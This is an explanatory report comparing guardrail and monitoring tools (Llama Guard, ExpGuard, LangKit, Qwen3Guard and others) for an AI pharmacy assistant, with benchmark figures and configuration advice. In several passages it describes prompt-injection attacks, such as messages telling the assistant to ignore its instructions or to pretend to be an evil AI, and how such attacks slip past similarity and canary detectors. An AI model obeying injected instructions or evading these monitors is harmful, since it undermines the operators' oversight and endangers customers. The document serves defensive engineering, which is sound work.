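Two of the 14 categories cover particular kinds of false statements, namely defamation and wrong information about how elections work, but none covers factual errors in general. An answer that gives the wrong opening hours or invents a refund policy doesn't violate any category.

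Even for categories that depend on facts, Llama Guard has only the knowledge it gained in training. Meta gives defamation, intellectual property and elections as examples, and recommends more complex systems where these risks matter a lot. Medicine doses have the same problem, because Llama Guard can't search the pharmacy's leaflets. It can compare a dose with the right source only if the developer puts that source in the prompt, a use Meta doesn't describe.

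The list also omits attempts to manipulate the assistant. A message that tells the assistant to ignore its instructions may contain nothing harmful in itself. Meta's *Llama Prompt Guard 2* describes two small models for detecting such attacks, with 86 million and 22 million parameters. They label text "benign" or "malicious" and accept at most 512 tokens at a time, so the application has to split longer texts. Instructions hidden in the content that Llama Guard is classifying can also change its classification.

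### How "specialized advice" applies to the pharmacy

Category S6 forbids answers that contain specialized financial, medical or legal advice, or that present dangerous activities or objects as safe. Read literally, the ban on medical advice would rule out much of what the pharmacy's assistant is meant to do. For example, "Leave six hours between tablets" is medical advice even when it comes straight from the leaflet.

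In practice the model is less strict, and Llama Guard 3 flagged few of the answers about pregnancy that Balloli and colleagues tested. But its flags are hard to predict and don't indicate whether the advice is wrong. A correct dose and one ten times too high are both medical advice. The second half of the category could separate them, but only if the model could identify which dose was dangerous. It scored near chance on drug interactions and contraindications in the *LingSante MedGuard Technical Report*, which suggests that it often couldn't.

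The pharmacy could remove S6 from the prompt. That would avoid the false alarms, but it would also remove the only category that clearly covers an answer such as "It's fine to take the whole box." Rewriting the category is probably better:

```
S6: Specialized Advice.
AI models should not recommend a medicine or dose for a customer's
own condition, or describe a dangerous use of a medicine as safe.
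AI models may repeat general instructions from a medicine leaflet.
```

Under this wording, an answer that recommends aspirin to the pregnant customer breaks the policy, but one that quotes the leaflet's general dose for adults does not, although it could be just as harmful to her. The pharmacy would still need the rule that sends questions about pregnancy to a pharmacist. It would also have to recalibrate the scores, since the old thresholds were set for the old policy.

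### ExpGuard: harmful requests in technical language

A general guard can also miss harmful content because it doesn't recognize specialist vocabulary. In finance, for example, a "haircut" is a reduction in the value assigned to an asset to allow for risk. Someone who asks for ways to hide large haircuts is asking for help misleading people about what assets are worth, but a guard that doesn't recognize the term may classify the request as safe.

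In *ExpGuard*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) built a guard model and a test set for such cases. They collected 2,646 technical terms from Wikipedia and had GPT-4o write harmful prompts around them, along with harmless prompts based on Wikipedia articles. Other models wrote answers and refusals. Three language models then labeled each item, and the researchers kept only items for which at least two chose the same category. The test set has 2,275 items, including 771 on medicine.

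The table shows F1 scores, in percent, for judging prompts and responses.

| Guard | Prompts: finance | Prompts: medicine | Prompts: law | Responses: finance | Responses: medicine | Responses: law |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 66.3 | 41.2 | 65.9 | 58.8 | 23.7 | 44.8 |
| Llama Guard 2 | 78.7 | 72.2 | 74.2 | 81.7 | 71.2 | 68.0 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 74.3 | 69.1 | 67.5 | 87.6 | 81.9 | 80.4 |
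| WildGuard | 84.8 | 81.0 | 88.0 | 82.4 | 62.8 | 83.1 |
| ExpGuard | 94.1 | 91.2 | 94.6 | 96.7 | 86.2 | 92.4 |

Llama Guard 3 was better than its predecessor at judging responses in all three fields but worse at judging prompts. Choi and colleagues did not test Llama Guard 4.

ExpGuard had an advantage because its specialized training data came from the same process as the test data. Training it without the specialized data lowered its overall F1 on prompts from 93.3 to 85.3, barely above WildGuard's 84.4, but on responses only from 92.7 to 92.0. The specialized data therefore explains most of ExpGuard's lead over WildGuard on prompts but very little of its lead on responses, which must come mainly from its other training data or the model itself.

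Experts checked only the financial part of the test set. They were co-authors with banking experience, and they agreed closely with the labels from the three language models. No doctor or pharmacist checked the medical labels. Some labels also depend on the policy. One example labelled harmful explains arbitrage betting, which means betting on every outcome of an event at different bookmakers to secure a profit. The researchers acknowledge that the practice isn't always illegal, so a guard that allows the explanation may be applying a different policy.

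For the pharmacy, ExpGuard might better filter harmful requests in medical language, such as a question about concealing the misuse of a drug. The test focuses on harmful requests and the answers to them, so a high score doesn't show that a guard would detect a wrong dose in an answer to an ordinary question.

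## LangKit: measuring text for monitoring

LangKit is an open-source Python library that measures properties of text, such as how easy an answer is to read or how closely it relates to the question. Llama Guard, by contrast, classifies one conversation at a time. The Seattle startup WhyLabs released LangKit in June 2023 to help companies monitor their language models. A second WhyLabs library, whylogs, condenses a day's measurements into a statistical summary that staff can compare with an earlier one. Neither library blocks messages unless developers write code to do so.

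### What each number represents

WhyLabs' *LLM Monitoring Modules* defines most of these measures. The last column shows why none of them gives the probability that an answer is wrong.

| Measure | What it represents | Why it isn't a probability of error |
|---|---|---|
| Readability | Reading ease or school grade, based on features such as sentence and word length | "Leave two hours between tablets" scores the same as "Leave six hours between tablets" |
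| Relevance | Cosine similarity between the embeddings of question and answer | A wrong dose can be as close to the question as the right one |
| Sentiment | Tone, from −1 (negative) to 1 (positive) | A correct warning about an overdose has a negative tone |
| Toxicity | A classifier's score for offensive language, from 0 to 1 | A polite answer can recommend a dangerous dose |
| Personal data | The first group of text patterns that matches, such as mailing addresses | The match may be the pharmacy's own address |
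| Similarity to known attacks | The highest cosine similarity to any stored attack | A new kind of attack may resemble none of them |
| Consistency | How far repeated answers agree | The model may make the same mistake every time |

The toxicity score comes closest to a probability, but it concerns offensive language, and the pharmacy would still have to calibrate it.

The pattern check reports only one group per text. If a message contains both a phone number and a home address, the result depends on which group comes first in the pattern file. A count of messages with addresses could therefore be too low.

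Several measures also depend on the language of the text. The sentiment tool uses a list of English words, so most Polish messages would score close to 0 whatever their tone.

### Similarity to known attacks

WhyLabs' *Navigating Threats* (2023) describes a collection of 2,164 known attacks and harmful requests. LangKit turns each new message into an embedding, compares it with the collection and keeps the highest similarity as the score. "Tell me a joke" scored 0.26, and "Tell me how to steal a car" scored 0.79. A message that told the model to pretend to be an evil AI and then asked how to bake a cake scored 0.57.

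A score of 0.79 means that the message is close to at least one stored example, not that 79% of such messages are attacks.

The `prompt.injection` column has had two meanings. In *LLM Monitoring Modules*, it holds the output of a classifier that WhyLabs warns has a high false-alarm rate and may be unsuitable for live use. If the pharmacy switched between versions that use different methods, the scores could shift sharply even if customers wrote the same messages.

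WhyLabs expected the similarity method to miss many attacks but raise few false alarms. *Evaluating the efficacy of LLM Safety Solutions* (Palit and Woods, 2025) tested it on 379 malicious and 121 harmless prompts. The method caught 21.8% of the malicious prompts and flagged 9.9% of the harmless ones. Putting the application's instructions before each prompt raised these figures to 45.3% and 14.8%. Some of the harmless prompts imitated attacks, so ordinary pharmacy questions would probably cause fewer false alarms. Still, at a rate of 9.9%, the method would wrongly flag about 9,800 messages a day.

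LangKit can also ask a model to repeat a random key while ignoring the customer's message. If the key is missing from the reply, the message probably overrode the instruction. This check needs an extra model call and can give different results for the same message. Palit and Woods tested what appears to be this method under the name "canary scanner". The scanner flagged none of the harmless prompts but caught only 13% of the malicious ones.

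### Consistency among repeated answers

SiliconANGLE's *WhyLabs releases open-source LangKit toolkit for monitoring large language models* (2023) called hallucination detection a core selling point of the toolkit. LangKit checks for hallucinations by comparing several answers to the same question, much as semantic entropy does.

WhyLabs' *Understanding and Mitigating LLM Hallucinations* (2023) explains three ways to make the comparison, all from a method called SelfCheckGPT. The simplest takes a sentence from the original answer and finds the most similar sentence in each new answer. In WhyLabs' example, the similarities are 0.69, 0.72 and 0.72. Their average is 0.71, so the hallucination score is 1 − 0.71 = 0.29.

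That number measures a difference in wording or meaning, so it isn't a 29% chance that the statement is false. This version is particularly risky for doses because sentences like "Leave four hours" and "Leave six hours" are very similar. The other versions use a model to check whether the new answers support the original sentence. They did considerably better in the original SelfCheckGPT tests.

### From a day's messages to a profile

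At the end of the day, the pharmacy has a table with one row per exchange and columns for the customer's message and the assistant's answer. This code measures the exchanges, summarizes the results and compares them with a saved summary from last month:

```python
measured = extract(today, schema=llm_metrics.init())
numbers = measured.drop(columns=["prompt", "response"])
profile = why.log(numbers).profile().view()

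scores = calculate_drift_scores(
    target_view=profile,
    reference_view=last_month,
    drift_map={"response.relevance_to_prompt": Hellinger()},
)
```

The `extract` function adds the measurements to each row. The `why.log` function then produces the statistical summary, called a profile in whylogs. According to WhyLabs' *logger overview*, which covers an older version, a profile contains each column's counts, minimum, maximum, median, variance, histogram and most frequent values. The code removes the original text before profiling because the frequent values could otherwise include customers' messages.

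Profiles are small and can be merged, as WhyLabs explains in the whylogs documentation. Ten servers can each profile their own traffic, and the pharmacy can combine the results into one profile for the day or the month. But nobody can recover an individual conversation from the averages and histograms, so the pharmacy needs a separate, protected log to investigate a problem.

The measurements take much longer to compute than the summary. The project description reproduced by Ecosyste.ms, a catalog of open-source software, gives speeds for two rented servers. The times below are calculated from those speeds for the pharmacy's 100,000 daily exchanges.

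| Measures | Without a graphics card | With a graphics card |
|---|---|---|
| Light set | 43 seconds | 40 seconds |
| Standard set for language models | 3.4 hours | 1.2 hours |
| All measures | 4.1 days | 15.5 hours |

The pharmacy could run the standard set overnight on a cheap server. It could run the slower measures on a random sample of 5,000 exchanges, which would take about five hours without a graphics card and would be large enough to reveal a substantial change.

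### Comparing two profiles

Drift is a change in the data over time. Suppose the supplier updates the assistant's model, which then starts each answer with a long general introduction. The answers may be just as accurate, but their relevance scores fall:

| Relevance score | Share last month | Share today |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.3 | 2% | 6% |
| 0.3 to 0.6 | 48% | 64% |
| Above 0.6 | 50% | 30% |

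The code above compares the two histograms using the Hellinger distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that don't overlap:

$$H = \sqrt{1 - \sum_i \sqrt{p_i q_i}}$$

Here $p_i$ and $q_i$ are the shares in group $i$ last month and today. With these three groups, the distance is about 0.15. Under the default limits in WhyLabs' *Drift Algorithm Configuration*, a distance from 0.15 to 0.4 means "possible drift" and a higher one means "drift".

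For numerical columns, whylogs normally uses the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test instead. NannyML's *Presenting Univariate Drift Detection Methods* defines the test's result as the largest distance between two cumulative distributions. If 50% of answers scored 0.6 or less last month and 70% do today, the distance is at least 0.20. The test also gives a p-value, the probability of a distance at least that large if nothing had changed. By default, whylogs reports drift if the p-value is below 0.05.

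That limit is too sensitive for a busy service. With 100,000 exchanges in each profile, the standard formula reports drift when the distance is only about 0.006. The ordinary difference between Monday and Sunday would probably exceed that. LangKit also computes 23 text statistics for each message and each answer, 46 in total, so even if nothing changed, a 5% limit would produce about two false reports per comparison on average.

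WhyLabs' *Supported Drift Algorithms* recommends the Hellinger distance because it causes fewer false alarms than some alternatives, but warns that it can miss small changes. The pharmacy should therefore choose a few measures, compare each day with the same weekday in earlier weeks, and set the limits from several weeks of normal traffic.

### When last month's threshold no longer fits

Suppose the pharmacy sends every answer with a relevance score below 0.3 to a pharmacist. Last month this rule escalated 2,000 answers a day, the most staff could review. After the update, it escalates 6,000 a day. The inline check still works as written, but the threshold has become unsuitable, and staff can detect this only from the daily total, not from any single escalated answer.

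A general drift score can miss even this. If the share below 0.3 had tripled while the rest of the distribution kept its shape, the Hellinger distance would be only 0.07, which whylogs classifies as "no drift". The pharmacy should therefore also record a 1 for each escalated answer and a 0 for every other, so that the column's average is the escalated share.

Monitoring the inputs is also useful, because the share of cases escalated can fall when a system gets worse, as it did in the image cascade that Mitra and colleagues tested. A profile of the images might have revealed the change.

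Providers can also change their models without notice. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) reports dozens of unexplained shifts across hundreds of language model services, found by comparing the probabilities of the first token of a model's replies over time. The pharmacy could do something similar by sending the assistant the same 500 questions every week and measuring the replies with LangKit. If the measurements change for those questions as well as for live traffic, the model or its instructions have probably changed. If they change only for live traffic, customers are probably asking different questions.

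Stable measurements don't show that the answers are still correct. If the new model told customers to wait two hours between tablets instead of six, every measure in the first table could stay the same. Only a pharmacist who checks a random sample of answers against the leaflets would be likely to notice.

*Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 94 publications and found that software does much of the detection of problems, while people still do much of the setup, investigation and response. There is little evidence on how well this works. Of the 78 publications that presented a monitoring method or tool, 45 included no formal evaluation and only nine tested it in live use.

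### Turning a measurement into a decision

To stop a single message, the application has to measure it before calling the assistant's model and then act on the result. This function uses the attack score, with thresholds chosen for illustration:

```python
schema = injections.init()

def decide(message):
    result = extract({"prompt": message}, schema=schema)
    score = result["prompt.injection"]

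    if score > 0.75:
        return "block"
    if score > 0.50:
        return "hand over"
    return "allow"
```

With WhyLabs' three examples, the application would allow the joke, send the evil AI message to a pharmacist and block the question about stealing a car. The attack score took an average of 35 milliseconds in Palit and Woods' main test, which is fast enough for this. Running all the measures would take about 3.6 seconds per exchange without a graphics card.

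The developers still have to write the refusal, build the review queue and decide what happens if `extract` crashes. Similarity scores aren't probabilities of harm, so the developers can't reuse the cost-based limits of 0.01 and 0.80 and need labeled messages to set the thresholds.

WhyLabs sold a program that sat between the application and the model and could block messages. Its data sheet, hosted by Microsoft, suggests first recording what the program would have done and checking for false alarms. The pharmacy could test its own function this way for a week before letting it block anything.

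### The end of WhyLabs

On January 23, 2025, WhyLabs released the code of its commercial monitoring platform and planned to shut down the hosted service for existing customers on March 9. Companies can run the platform themselves, but WhyLabs accepts no outside contributions and makes no changes on request. Anyone who builds the platform also needs a license for Highcharts, the commercial software that draws some of its graphs.

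Apple acquired WhyLabs in a deal that the European Commission dates to January 24, according to GeekWire. The Commission says Apple gained a non-exclusive license to WhyLabs' technology and the right to hire certain employees. The founders now work at Apple, and WhyLabs announced on its website that it was discontinuing operations.

LangKit's last known code change was on November 22, 2024, according to an automatically compiled listing by Enterprise DNA, a data training company. In November 2026, PyPI still listed version 0.0.35 as the newest, and that version almost certainly dates from 2024 or earlier. The last update to whylogs was on December 3, 2024, according to the package tracker DepScope.

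A new system should probably not depend on either library. LangKit's license allows copying, and many of its measures are short wrappers around public models and other libraries. The pharmacy could copy the few measures it needs and store a daily histogram of each in its own database.

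## How the four tools compare

NeMo Guardrails, Guardrails AI, Llama Guard and LangKit mostly do different jobs, so the pharmacy could use all four in one system. NeMo Guardrails would run the checks in order and act on their results, and Llama Guard would be one of those checks. Guardrails AI would test the fields of an order, and LangKit would measure the day's conversations. Some functions overlap. For example, NeMo Guardrails and Guardrails AI can both mask personal data and call a version of Llama Guard.

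### One dose question in all four tools

A customer writes: "My daughter is six and has liver disease. How much paracetamol can I give her?" The assistant finds the leaflet and drafts an answer with the standard dose for a six-year-old, but leaves out the warning that people with liver disease should ask a doctor first. The following walk-through is based on the tools' documentation, not on a test.

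NeMo Guardrails could stop the assistant before it drafts anything. If the developers have written a flow for questions about children or liver disease, and the model labels the message correctly, the flow notifies a pharmacist and sends the customer a fixed message. Without such a flow, a fact-checking rail can compare the draft with the leaflet, but the draft would probably pass because the dose is in the leaflet. The developers still have to write the flow, build the pharmacist's queue and find out how often the model mislabels messages.

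Guardrails AI works best if the draft has a fixed format, with fields for the medicine, age, dose and illnesses. A range validator can check that the dose is within the limits for a six-year-old, which the pharmacists have to supply. A custom validator could reject any draft that lists an illness. The library would then raise an error, which the application can turn into a hand-off. But if the model leaves the illness field blank, the draft passes.

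Llama Guard would almost certainly classify the question as safe. It might label the draft "safe" too, or it might label it "unsafe" with the code for specialized advice because the draft recommends a dose for a particular child. Either way, the application has to decide what to do next, and the verdict doesn't show whether the dose is right for her.

LangKit would score the draft as easy to read, close in meaning to the question and not toxic, but none of these scores would show that the warning is missing. If the pharmacy runs LangKit overnight, the scores will arrive hours after the customer has received the answer.

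The missing warning therefore gets through unless someone has written a rule for patients like this one. Asking another language model to judge the text may not help. *From Evaluation to Guardrails* (Pakzad, 2026) describes tests at Mozilla.ai in which guardrails given only the text often approved answers about asylum that they could not verify. Pakzad's team then gave the judging models tools such as web search, and 35 conference participants compared judges with and without them. The verdicts with and without tools agreed 90% of the time, although in one case the judge with tools found a factual error that the other missed. Claude Sonnet 4.6 searched on every run, while GPT-5 Nano rarely did. If the pharmacy uses such a judge, its software should always fetch the leaflet's warnings instead of relying on the model to search for them.

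### What each tool supplies

| | NeMo Guardrails | Guardrails AI | Llama Guard | LangKit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Job | Runs checks and acts on the results | Tests and repairs text or data | Classifies content under a safety policy | Measures text for monitoring |
| Place in the pipeline | Input, dialog, retrieval, tool calls, output | Around one model call | Wherever the application calls it | Usually after the conversation |
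| Output | Allow, block or rewrite | Pass or fail, with the original, repaired or empty output | "Safe", or "unsafe" with category codes | A table of measurements |
| Confidence score exposed | Some rails attach one | Not in the pass-or-fail result | Yes, if the application reads the token probabilities | No, the numbers measure other things |
| Threshold supported | In some rails or a custom flow | In some validators | Only in the application | Only in the application |
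| Abstention or hand-off | In a flow the developer writes | Can return nothing, but only after a failed check | No | No |
| License | Apache 2.0 | Apache 2.0 | Llama 4 Community License | Apache 2.0 |
| Latest release | 0.24.0 or newer (2026) | 0.11.0 or newer (2026) | Llama Guard 4 (April 2025) | 0.0.35 (2024 or earlier) |
| Maintainer, December 2026 | NVIDIA | The original team, now at Harvey | Meta | None |

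None of the four tools comes with a working review queue or a calibrated probability that an answer is correct. The pharmacy's developers have to supply the confidence score for answers, the threshold, the hand-off and the log. Pharmacists also have to label a sample of messages and answers for calibration, which is probably the most expensive part.

It is risky to rely on a guard model's built-in verdict instead of setting a threshold. *Agent Safety From Within* (2026) tested guards on six benchmarks of harmful behavior by AI agents, using each guard's official decision rule. On one benchmark, every log that Qwen3Guard 4B flagged was harmful, but it flagged fewer than 1% of the harmful logs. Across the six benchmarks, the gap between the share of flags that were correct and the share of harmful logs caught averaged 90 percentage points for Qwen3Guard and 49 for Llama Guard 3.

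### Fourteen guard models on the same prompts

*Benchmarking Open-Source Safety Guard Models* (Harsh, Sarmah and Pasquali, 2026) tested 14 guard models on 79,331 English prompts, 55% of them unsafe. The table shows seven of the models, with false-alarm rates calculated from the published results. Qwen3Guard appears twice because it can also label a prompt "controversial".

| Guard model | Parameters | Miss rate | False-alarm rate |
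|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard, "controversial" counts as unsafe | 4 billion | 16% | 46% |
| Nemotron Safety Guard | 8 billion | 23% | 31% |
| WildGuard | 7 billion | 26% | 33% |
| Granite Guardian | 8 billion | 31% | 25% |
| Qwen3Guard, "controversial" counts as safe | 4 billion | 53% | 7% |
| ShieldGemma | 2 billion | 55% | 12% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 12 billion | 67% | 11% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 20 billion | 75% | 7% |

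Harsh and colleagues rank the models by how much unsafe content they catch, which puts Qwen3Guard first. That ranking favors models that flag a lot, and Qwen3Guard flagged almost half of the acceptable prompts. The stricter reading of its labels gives a fairer comparison. At a false-alarm rate of 7%, Qwen3Guard caught 47% of the unsafe prompts and gpt-oss-safeguard caught 25%. Qwen3Guard also missed less and raised fewer false alarms than Llama Guard 4, a model three times its size.

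The researchers merged "controversial" with "unsafe" because, in their view, a live system must either block or allow a prompt. Qwen3Guard labeled 37% of the unsafe prompts and 39% of the acceptable ones "controversial", so a prompt with that label was about as likely to be unsafe as the average prompt in the test. If a system has human reviewers and few enough of these prompts, sending them to a person makes more sense than blocking them all.

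#### What the prompts measure

The high miss rates are weaker evidence about how the guards handle harmful requests than they seem, because about 85% of the prompts are snippets of web text from the RealToxicityPrompts dataset. Another classifier, the Perspective API, supplied their labels. A snippet counted as unsafe if its highest toxicity score was above 0.5. Each score was an average over the snippet and the text that followed it, so if the guards received only the snippets, some labels depend partly on text that the guards were not given.

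All the acceptable prompts come from the same source, and 79% of them scored between 0.3 and 0.5, close to the limit. The false-alarm rates would probably be much lower on questions about opening hours.

Llama Guard 4 caught only 22% of the unsafe web snippets, but 92% and 93% of the harmful requests in two other datasets, HarmBench and StrongREJECT. It missed so many of the snippets partly because its policy has no category for profanity. It also scored higher in other tests, with an average F1 of 82.5 in *GLiGuard* compared with 46.8 here. Qwen3Guard 8B still did better in *GLiGuard*, scoring 88.7. *Exstill* (2026) also found Qwen3Guard 4B the most accurate of six guards, but the Qwen3Guard models and gpt-oss-safeguard flagged 18% to 29% of harmless prompts that sound harmful. Another guard with 4 billion parameters flagged only 9.8% of these prompts and detected harm almost as well.

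Harsh and colleagues work at Domyn, an AI company, but did not test a Domyn model, so they had no obvious reason to favor one of the guards. They used only the guards' written verdicts, and the areas under the ROC curve (AUROC) they report are exactly what those verdicts give without confidence scores. Llama Guard 4 might do much better with a lower threshold, but we can't tell from these results. Hu released confidence scores for four guards with Safety-Flag, which makes it possible to compare those guards at different thresholds.

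#### Response times

Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency* measured accuracy and also latency, which Harsh and colleagues did not measure. Artificial Analysis ran the test in partnership with NVIDIA, which develops several of the guards, but says it carried out the analysis independently. It timed each model on 450 prompts, sent one at a time, mostly on powerful NVIDIA graphics cards. A busy service with cheaper hardware would respond more slowly.

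The length of a guard's reply can affect its speed more than the size of the model does. *GLiGuard* reports that ShieldGemma, with 27 billion parameters, was faster than the much smaller Qwen3Guard models because it writes only "Yes" or "No". The GLiGuard model, a small classifier that doesn't generate text, had up to 16.6 times lower latency than the guards based on language models.

### Decision models and conventional guardrails

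A decision model takes a question and a fixed set of answers, and returns a probability for each answer without writing any text. TypeSafe released one called Jev on September 15, 2026, and about ten companies had similar products within weeks. The pharmacy could ask, "Does this reply recommend a dose for a particular person?" and get a probability of 0.83 for "yes". It could use that score in a review band, but would have to calibrate it first.

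In *Benchmarking AI decision models against traditional guardrails* (2026), Cyril and two colleagues at the software company Red Hat compared Jev with Red Hat's own guardrails on safety, cost and latency. Red Hat (2026) describes those guardrails as separate detectors for abuse, prompt injection, gibberish and unsafe content, along with text patterns and other fixed rules. Red Hat has a commercial interest in these guardrails because it sells the platform that runs them, and its *Developing LLM guardrail configs locally with NeMo Guardrails* (2026) describes a partnership with NVIDIA to develop and support NeMo Guardrails.

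In *Decision model benchmark*, Bennett (2026) compared eight decision models on detecting hallucinations, evaluating answers and choosing tools for an agent. The best ones were about equally accurate but differed in speed, price and where they can run. Most changed their answers when the question was worded badly. A pharmacy that uses a decision model should therefore settle the wording before it calibrates the scores, and recalibrate after any change. Bennett works for Arize, which sells evaluation software and has used Jev for guardrails, so its interest is opposed to Red Hat's.

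### Why a guard model's score can't rank a framework

Llama Guard has an F1 score on a given test, but NeMo Guardrails is a framework, so its score depends on how the developer configures it. If it runs only Llama Guard and blocks whatever Llama Guard flags, it gets Llama Guard's score. If the developer replaces Llama Guard with Qwen3Guard, the score changes even though the framework is the same.

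A ranking that includes both kinds of product compares particular configurations. Guardrails AI (2025), for example, presented an index of open-source and commercial guardrails in which the company was "a top performer". Its library offers dozens of validators, so the result depends on which ones the company chose to test, and it had an obvious interest in the outcome.

Frameworks have to be tested as part of the whole system. NVIDIA provides software that runs a set of conversations through a configuration and records policy compliance, latency and the number of model calls. The pharmacy can choose a guard model by swapping models within a fixed configuration. It can choose a framework by running the same guard model in each one and comparing delays, behavior during outages and the amount of code its developers have to write.

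### Alternatives for each part

Qwen3Guard and ShieldGemma could replace Llama Guard. Qwen3Guard has the better results, and the application can use its third label as a rough signal of doubt. ShieldGemma can take a short guideline written by the developer.

gpt-oss-safeguard could also replace Llama Guard where the rules change often. It reads a policy supplied by the developer and reasons about it before giving a label. According to OpenAI's *Technical report Research Preview of gpt-oss-safeguard*, it comes in sizes of 20 billion and 120 billion parameters, handles only text and has an Apache 2.0 license. The reasoning takes time, and another guard that reasoned first gave scores of almost exactly 0 or 1, so this may be a poor source of confidence scores. It would fit better as the second stage of a cascade.

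IBM's *Granite Guardian* paper describes checks that Llama Guard lacks, on whether retrieved passages are relevant to the question and whether they support the answer. Granite Guardian could therefore do the job of NeMo Guardrails' fact-checking rail as well as Llama Guard's.

Mozilla.ai's any-guardrail could replace the code that connects an application to its guard models, unless the application needs Llama Guard 3's score.

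LLM Guard, a popular set of 15 input and 20 output checks from Protect AI, is no longer a good choice for a new system. Its repository became read-only on July 9, 2026, and its README states that development and maintenance have ended, according to Agent Security Index's *Prompt-injection firewalls & guardrails*. Cankurt (2026), in *LLM Guard*, dates the last release to May 2025 and adds that the models behind the checks are also unmaintained. The package still installs, and its MIT license allows anyone to repair a copy, according to Grepture's *LLM Guard Is Archived*. Grepture sells a competing product, but it sensibly advises listing the checks in use before replacing anything, and says most teams run only about four.

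### A low-risk shopping assistant

An online clothes shop has an assistant that answers questions about sizes and returns and can put items in a basket, but can't take payments. Little harm is done if the guard misses an insult, but a customer who is wrongly refused may shop elsewhere. For this reason, Artificial Analysis recommends a permissive guard for consumer chat.

The shop could run Qwen3Guard 4B on incoming messages and accept those it labels "controversial". In the test by Harsh and colleagues, that setting had few false alarms and still caught more than Llama Guard 4. The shop should first try it on a few hundred ordinary messages, given the false alarms in *Exstill*. An output check is probably unnecessary because the topics are harmless and the main model has its own safety training.

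Ordinary code can check that each item exists, the quantity is reasonable and the price comes from the catalog. These checks are too simple to justify depending on Guardrails AI. The shop doesn't need NeMo Guardrails either, since no topic requires a fixed sequence of steps.

Suppose a wrong answer costs the shop 8 on average and passing a question to staff costs 4. By Chow's rule, the assistant should answer whenever it is more than 50% likely to be right. Very few answers would fall below that threshold, so a link to the contact form is enough, and a calibrated confidence score would hardly be worth its cost.

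If the guard breaks down, messages can go through unchecked. Splunk's *Implementing AI Guardrails* recommends failing open and alerting staff when a check takes longer than 200 milliseconds. The basket check should fail closed, because a wrong order is worse than a short delay. A daily count of flagged messages and a small sample of conversations would be enough for monitoring.

### The pharmacy assistant

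The pharmacy has more to lose from a wrong answer, and it has pharmacists who can take over.

| Part | Choice | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation control | NeMo Guardrails with the LLMRails engine | Questions about children, pregnancy or liver disease must go to a pharmacist however confident the model is |
| Backup for those rules | A word search in ordinary code | The model may give a message the wrong label |
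| Harmful messages | Qwen3Guard 4B, with "controversial" messages going to a pharmacist | It caught 98% of the prompts about suicide and self-harm, compared with 82% for Llama Guard 4 |
| Orders and prescriptions | Ordinary code inside each function | Login, quantity and product have exact answers |
| Support from the leaflets | Granite Guardian | Guards such as Llama Guard don't compare an answer with its sources |
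| Confidence in answers | Agreement among repeated answers, calibrated on answers that pharmacists have marked | None of the four tools supplies this score |
| Outages | Fail closed for medicine questions and orders | A delay is usually safer than an unchecked dose |
| Monitoring | The pharmacy's own daily counts and a weekly sample | LangKit has no maintainer |

Qwen3Guard is the least certain choice. The 98% figure comes from only 173 prompts, with "controversial" counted as unsafe. The pharmacy should compare Qwen3Guard with Llama Guard 4 on its own messages, including those in Polish, at the same false-alarm rate.

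Red Hat's *Enabling AI safety with NeMo Guardrails* describes an alternative for tool calls, in which every call passes through a gateway that applies the rails. That would be useful if the pharmacy later ran several agents, but with one assistant and a few functions, it is simpler to put the checks in the functions.

The review queue limits how strict all these checks can be. Splunk advises keeping the combined false-alarm rate below 2%. At 2%, the checks would flag 1,980 acceptable messages a day, and the pharmacists can review only 2,000. If 1,000 customers a day ask about children, pregnancy or serious illness, those questions use half of that capacity, leaving room for only 1,000 doubtful messages. The pharmacy should measure how many messages its fixed rules send to the queue before setting thresholds for the other checks.
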